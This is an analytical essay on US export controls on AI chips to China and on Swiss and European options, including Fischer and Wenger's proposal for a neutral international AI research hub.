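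Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter of 2026 but has since stopped shipping them, despite US government approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

The November rule closes a gap in the old controls, under which Chinese companies that could not import restricted chips could still rent them in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors, somewhat more than the University of Texas at Austin bought in 2024. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia,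 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, though it exempts many American-owned operations.

The number of restricted chips that have already been smuggled into China is uncertain. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country. At one to two kilowatts for each processor and its cooling, that would be around a million chips. This is a single firm's figure, but if it is even roughly right, the smuggling is no longer small-scale.

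Congress has blamed both Nvidia and lax enforcement by the Commerce Department. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Stepansky, 2026) reports that Nvidia will now make some cloud providers verify who uses its chips and where. The Commerce Department's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule.

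### Can denial last without the allies?

Supporters of controls see this record as a reason for stricter ones. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that controls are essential and that weak enforcement lets rivals strengthen their armies and economies, though it warns that excessive restrictions could damage American industry. On this view, smuggling and China's small share of the world's AI computing power both show how badly China needs the chips.

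The opposing case is that the controls help Chinese chipmakers in a way their own government could not. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls may be giving a market to Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese suppliers. Castellano writes for investors, and the $70 billion refers to the size of the opportunity, not to sales already made. Fischer's history also complicates the argument. China was pursuing self-reliance long before the 2022 controls, so the controls can't have caused that effort, although she agrees that American pressure intensified it.

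Much of this disagreement depends on whether China can get advanced chipmaking machines. A protected home market helps Huawei only if Chinese factories can make enough good chips to supply it. As long as those factories lack the best equipment, the controls probably hurt China more by limiting its computing power than they help it by giving its chipmakers customers. If Dutch or Japanese suppliers fill the gap, or Chinese firms learn to build the machines themselves, Washington will have given Chinese chipmakers those customers and lost its means of holding them back. Fischer is right that Washington needs its allies' consent, but that consent directly affects only what allied suppliers sell. Even with full consent, Chinese firms might still advance by building their own machines.

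The United States can restrict sales of finished Nvidia and AMD chips without Dutch or Japanese agreement, because both companies are American. But it needs cooperation from the countries where resellers and data centres operate. In her chapter, Fischer concentrates on allies that make advanced technology and says little about places such as Malaysia, which matter because chips pass through them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had noticed this difficulty in the Gulf, where the Biden administration restricted top-end chips for some countries while approving a major deal between Microsoft and G42, the leading technology company of the United Arab Emirates.

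The answer also depends on how long the restrictions have to last. Fischer's claim is about the long run. Someone who expects AGI within two or three years can accept leaky restrictions that anger allies, because they only have to hold until then. In a rivalry that lasts decades, the same restrictions seem a poor choice, because every year gives China more time to replace the machines it is denied and allies more time to design American parts out of their products.

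### Fischer's forecasts of 2023

Fischer expected the controls to spread from semiconductors to fields such as quantum technology, biotechnology and clean energy. She was right about the first two. The Commerce Department added quantum computers to its control list in September 2024 and some laboratory equipment for biotechnology in January 2025. The department has also moved from goods towards services, as the remote-access rule shows.

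She also thought that Washington would keep tightening restrictions whichever party won in 2024, since toughness on China was one of the few things both parties agreed on. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards wider controls since October 2022, though "in fits and starts". That describes the overall direction fairly, but it makes her forecast look more accurate than it was. The president has allowed sales of a restricted chip in return for a quarter of the proceeds, which is more than a pause on the way to stricter rules. Fischer didn't consider that a government might use the controls as a bargaining chip.

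Fischer's most cautious forecast was that a Republican president, "possibly even Trump", might return to coercing allies. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from allies and industry, which counts against the forecast. But it then imposed licence requirements on five more countries and kept the worldwide reach of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced chips. The harshest pressure on the Dutch comes from a bipartisan bill, so they might have faced it under a different president too.

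## What Europe and Switzerland can do, and whether cooperation is possible

The Dutch government can argue with Washington over export controls because ASML makes machines no other company can make. Most countries have nothing comparable to bargain with. As Fischer and Wenger warned in 2019, they depend on a few foreign companies for AI and on foreign governments for access to it. Fischer expected them to come under growing pressure to choose a side.

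### The European Union on the sidelines

In her 2023 chapter, Fischer found the EU poorly prepared for that pressure. It had stayed out of the Dutch-American talks, although it had its own forum, the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, set up in 2021. That forum had helped coordinate controls on Russia, but member states hesitated to use it against China. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen also seemed to favour a harder line on Beijing than Charles Michel, then president of the European Council.

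Fischer warned that if the EU did not "wake up to the new geopolitical realities", its members might make their own deals with Washington that would affect the rest. She advised the EU to settle its position on strategic export controls and work out which technologies Washington might restrict next. The dispute over ASML has so far looked much as she feared, with the Netherlands still arguing much of its case itself.

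The chapter concentrates on American pressure, but China restricts European companies too. According to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *The European strategic approach to technological security*, the Chinese market shares of Nokia and Ericsson have fallen by two-thirds since 2020, while Huawei and ZTE have lost only 5 to 10 per cent in Europe. An EU position that responded only to American pressure would leave China's restrictions unaddressed.

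### France's attempt at technological sovereignty

In *Frankreich*, Fischer (2022) describes France as Europe's leader in "tech geopolitics", meaning domestic and foreign measures that together preserve a government's freedom of action. President Macron's government believed that a state's political sovereignty now depends on its technological capabilities. It introduced a visa for technology workers, cut company taxes and raised more late-stage funding for start-ups.

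France treated American technology companies less consistently. Macron courted their investment at an annual summit in Versailles, while the French competition authority fined Apple a record 1.1 billion euros in 2020. From 2021, foreign companies could offer certain cloud services only together with French ones. The government also tightened its screening of foreign investment several times. It was the first in Europe to write a separate military strategy for AI.

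Fischer judged France's results mixed. France wanted 25 start-ups worth at least a billion euros each by 2025 and reached that number in 2022. But it still lacked big stock market listings and spent less on AI than some other European states. Critics also said that letting American firms into French cloud projects put French data at risk.

France also used the EU to pursue goals it could not achieve alone. It helped initiate the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulate large online platforms, and contributed eight billion euros to joint European projects in fields such as chips and cloud computing. France and 17 other member states set up a ten-billion-euro fund to help start-ups grow. Yet the member states could not agree on what "technological sovereignty" meant, and Fischer thought it was too early to say whether the initiatives would work.

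She expected the policy to outlast the 2022 presidential election, in which technology was a minor issue. In *Digital Sovereignty Review of Macron’s Term*, Pannier was more worried by the campaign, because the candidates had weak proposals on international technology policy while other countries were building foreign policies around technology. France has not escaped its dependence since. SKEMA Publika (2026), a French business school's think tank, warns that an organisation running its production lines on foreign AI is at the mercy of the model's publisher. It sees open or local models, such as those of the French company Mistral AI, as a promising way to avoid this.

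### Advice for a small exporting country

Switzerland can't copy France, because it is much smaller and has no vote in the EU. *Three options for Switzerland in its dealings with China* (2022), a study by the market-liberal think tank Avenir Suisse, shows how lopsided Switzerland's trading position is. The EU, the United States and China account for 70 per cent of Swiss trade in goods, but Switzerland accounts for only 1.5 per cent of American goods trade and 0.7 per cent of China's.

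In her 2022 text on decoupling, Fischer argues that it is neither desirable nor feasible for Switzerland to join an American or a Chinese technology sphere, or to duplicate whole supply chains. She recommends that the government instead list strategic technologies, check their supply chains for weak points and design specific remedies. It should also keep investing in universities and start-ups, and make scientific cooperation more central to its relations with other countries. Universities and companies should teach their staff to recognise attempts to take technical know-how abroad illicitly. Because the work involves foreign, economic, science and security policy, the ministries would have to do it together.

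The Swiss Federal Council had already begun some of this in its *China Strategy 2021–24* (2021), which announced bodies to coordinate the ministries on China. Fischer's advice improves on that strategy by also covering the United States. Avenir Suisse notes that the government had no comparable strategy for that country.

The list of strategic technologies is her most practical suggestion, but it would be hard to keep short. She defines a strategic technology as one that is key to Switzerland's prosperity, security or values, and lobbyists could argue that almost any advanced product qualifies. Switzerland also can't stay outside the American sphere just by deciding to, because the US Foreign Direct Product Rule can apply to Swiss companies regardless of their government's position on neutrality.

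### The research hub and the tech intermediary

Fischer and Wenger's 2019 proposal relies on science diplomacy, the use of joint research to build or keep up relations between states. Fischer and Wenger cite the International Space Station and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as projects that helped states to cooperate politically. They thought AI suited the approach because its researchers came from many countries, published openly and had harshly criticised governments for restricting exchange. They wanted a politically neutral hub for basic AI research with four functions:

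- **Research:** It would bring top researchers together across borders. They would also explore alternatives to deep learning, the method behind most recent advances, with help from fields such as neuroscience.
- **Risks:** Technical researchers would work with social scientists and humanities scholars on safety and on making automated decisions transparent.
- **Norms:** The hub's researchers would advise on rules for AI, so that a few powerful actors don't write them alone.
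- **Training:** Master's and doctoral students would spend part of their education there and take what they learned to later jobs.

All states could join the hub, though Fischer and Wenger expected a "coalition of the willing" to start it. The founders would have to come from several regions, or other countries would suspect a bloc of seeking its own advantage. Members would contribute according to their means, in money or in kind, and share the results. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the hub could be independent but report regularly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

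Switzerland seemed a credible host because it is neutral and stable, has UN offices and is outside the EU. It had also made a particular effort to keep military research out of CERN. The shorter version in Diplomatic Courier adds that the hub would serve the national interest by promoting Switzerland as a leading place for research. It would presumably also have benefited ETH Zurich, where both authors worked.

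By 2022, Fischer had a more modest idea, in which Switzerland would act as a tech intermediary only on separate projects addressing food insecurity, water shortages and renewable energy. She doesn't explain the change, but these subjects are further from military use than basic AI research, and working on them doesn't require a new international organisation. Eight months later, however, she named clean energy among the technologies that Washington might restrict next.

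### Alignment, hedging or a European laboratory

Avenir Suisse sets out three options for Switzerland, depending on how much pressure the country faces. Under the most pressure, it would close ranks with the West. If Switzerland has to choose, the economic figures support that option. American investors hold 49 per cent of the foreign capital in the country and Chinese investors 1 per cent. Of the 2.1 million jobs that benefit from exports, 17 per cent depend on the American market and 6 per cent on the Chinese. In 2023, Switzerland exported about three times as much to the United States as to China (Avenir Suisse, 2025).

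Neutrality leaves Switzerland legal room to align with other states. International law requires a neutral state to stay out of other states' wars, close its territory to the warring parties and not supply them with arms. Keeping an equal distance from all states is a political convention, which the government can change. Alignment would still make it hard for Switzerland to act as an intermediary on technology, because Beijing would have little reason to trust it.

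The less dramatic alternative is hedging, in which a state keeps up ties with both sides so that a break with either does it less harm. *Strategic Choices for Switzerland in the US-China Competition* (Grano and Weber, 2023) treats Switzerland as a "small power" with a long-standing but evolving practice of neutrality. Its recent behaviour looks a lot like hedging. In April 2025, Switzerland had senior politicians in Washington and Beijing at the same time (Tang and Miller, 2025, *Switzerland sends top politicians to U.S. and China at the same time*). Fischer's supply chain advice would fit a hedging policy well, but hedging protects only Switzerland, while the intermediary role she proposes is also meant to help the two powers.

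The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed the most ambitious alternative, a European "CERN for AI" that would leave China out. It wants 35 billion euros over three years for the project's computing. The project would be open to partnerships with "like-minded" countries outside the EU, which could include Switzerland.

| | Research hub (2019) | Tech intermediary (2022) | CERN for AI |
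|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Basic AI research, risks and norms | Food, water and energy | Trustworthy general-purpose AI |
| Participants | All states that wish to join | American and Chinese partners | EU, plus like-minded states |
| Form | International organisation | Separate projects | One hub for researchers, one to five for computing |
| Money | Contributions according to means | Not specified | €35 billion over three years for computing |

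Both proposed laboratories are compared to CERN, but they would have different purposes. Fischer and Wenger wanted theirs to soften the rivalry, whereas the European plan would make Europe a stronger competitor. A group of like-minded states can more easily agree on security rules and funding, but it resembles the kind of bloc Fischer and Wenger wanted to avoid.

### Would both powers accept the host?

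Swiss neutrality has become harder to explain. The government declined to join EU sanctions on China in 2021 but adopted those on Russia in 2022, although it had worried that doing so would damage its credibility as a mediator. In her text on decoupling, written a few months later, Fischer still counted neutrality among Switzerland's strengths but did not discuss the sanctions.

The United States and China already put pressure on Switzerland. Swissinfo reported that a US congressional committee questioned the Zurich company ABB about its work with Chinese state-owned companies on cranes for American ports. China's pressure is quieter. After Taiwan's elections in January 2024, Switzerland sent no public congratulations and a few days later received China's premier in Bern, according to Swissinfo.

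That caution extends to science, where the Swiss government has been reluctant to sign a research agreement with Taiwan. Chih-Jen Shih, a Taiwanese professor at ETH Zurich, calls this reluctance a mistake. The chipmaker TSMC runs a research programme on seven-nanometre chips with partner universities, but Swissinfo found no Swiss institute among them. If Switzerland limits its own science to avoid offending Beijing, the Chinese may keep attending talks it hosts, but Americans will wonder how neutral it is.

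American officials may care less about where the hub is than about who takes part. They worry about what Chinese researchers and companies might learn or compute, and locating the laboratory in Zurich doesn't remove that worry. If Chinese companies used the hub's computers heavily, the November 2026 rule on remote access could require a licence for its chips. An American government could therefore block much of the hub's work without questioning Swiss neutrality.

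### Can a public laboratory keep up?

Fischer and Wenger attributed private companies' lead to computing power, data, money and attractive salaries. They hoped that a jointly funded hub could offer equipment that no member could afford alone. The Centre for Future Generations has since estimated that a similar project would cost 35 billion euros over three years. That is nearly 12 billion a year, several times what CERN spends, and CERN never had to compete with private companies for its accelerators.

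Another weakness of the comparison with CERN is that AI researchers can use a distant data centre from their own desks, whereas physicists have to share one giant accelerator. When the European Commission considered a central "lighthouse" in 2020, some scientists doubted that a single organisation could tackle all of AI's problems, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020).

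Most of what Fischer and Wenger proposed does not require training a frontier model, though. Researchers can study risks, advise on norms and teach students with open-weight models, which now trail the best closed ones by months. Work on alternatives to deep learning might also need less computing power, at least at first. But a hub would need the companies' permission to examine their unreleased models, where new dangers may appear first. So a public hub could do useful work, but it probably could not steer the development of AI, which was the larger hope in 2019.

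### Does open research help armies?

The proposal also conflicts with Fischer's earlier worries. In 2018 she described how the Chinese military could benefit from civilian AI and asked Swiss politicians to consider where foreign specialists might use their training. The hub she and Wenger proposed a year later would train such specialists and share its results with every member. They answer that it would serve peaceful purposes, as CERN does. But particle physics has few direct military uses, whereas a better method for recognising objects can be used in military drones as well as in hospitals.

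Her 2023 chapter cites India's first nuclear test, in 1974, as a warning that a promise of peaceful use may not be enough. The test relied partly on technology that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and seven countries responded by creating a group to control nuclear exports.

Chinese researchers can already read most published AI research, and Chinese companies build some of the best open models, so another open laboratory would probably add little to what the Chinese military can get. The risk depends mostly on what the laboratory studies. Research on targeting would be much harder to defend than work on making AI systems reliable, which would help any army that uses them but could also prevent accidents that neither side wants.

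### What Switzerland and others have built

Cyber Valley's *ETH Zurich launches joint initiative for trustworthy AI* announced the Swiss AI Initiative as a joint project of ETH Zurich and EPFL, its sister university in Lausanne. The universities launched it in December 2023 to develop transparent and reliable AI on the new Alps supercomputer. The initiative gives Switzerland some of the research capacity that Fischer and Wenger wanted, but it lacks the member states and the link to the UN that they proposed. The similarity doesn't show that their proposal led to the initiative. The Swiss Science Council still urges the government to adopt a long-term national strategy for AI computing.

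Geneva has done better as a meeting place. According to SCNAT, the Swiss Academy of Sciences, Switzerland co-convenes AI for Good, a platform that the UN's telecommunications agency organises with more than 40 other UN bodies. This can't be a result of the hub proposal either, because the AI for Good summit came first. Fischer and Wenger mention that others had already suggested an international research platform there.

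A rival Swiss proposal, *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence* (Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn, 2019), urged Switzerland to support a scientific UN panel that would assess AI. This idea came closer to reality, as the UN now has such a panel. It probably helped that assessing research costs much less than conducting it and requires governments to share far less.

The EU has moved towards its own laboratory with RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Centre for Future Generations thought RAISE could become the research part of a CERN for AI, but warned in *the RAISE trilemma* that without focus it could end up as "everything and nothing at once".

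China has built a coalition too, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Beijing founded it in July 2026, and it has 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It appeals to developing countries that fear dependence on a few American companies, and Fischer and Wenger wanted their hub to address much the same fear. Now that a Chinese-led organisation exists, a neutral one is more desirable, but recruiting members for it is also harder.

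### Washington and Beijing talk directly

American and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for what China's commerce ministry called the two countries' first dialogue on AI. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. That week, President Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

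After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington a few days later, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. But China's statement, quoted beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls it AI. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points to a more serious problem, that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

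The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent then said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

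These talks weaken the case for an intermediary who carries messages or brings the two governments together. They also suggest that rivalry doesn't rule out cooperation, because the two governments kept talking even after Washington tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting. But the governments have agreed on little that requires either side to open its laboratories, and have announced no joint research of the kind Fischer proposed.

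A neutral country might be more useful for checking promises. At the UN Security Council in September, Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to verify each other's commitments. Neither power is likely to welcome the other's inspectors into its data centres, so scientists in a third country could develop and test methods that both trust. Fischer and Wenger used the IAEA only as a model for the hub's link to the UN, but its inspections may be the more useful precedent. They work because governments accept them, and Trump's rejection of international control makes anything similar in AI unlikely while he is in office.
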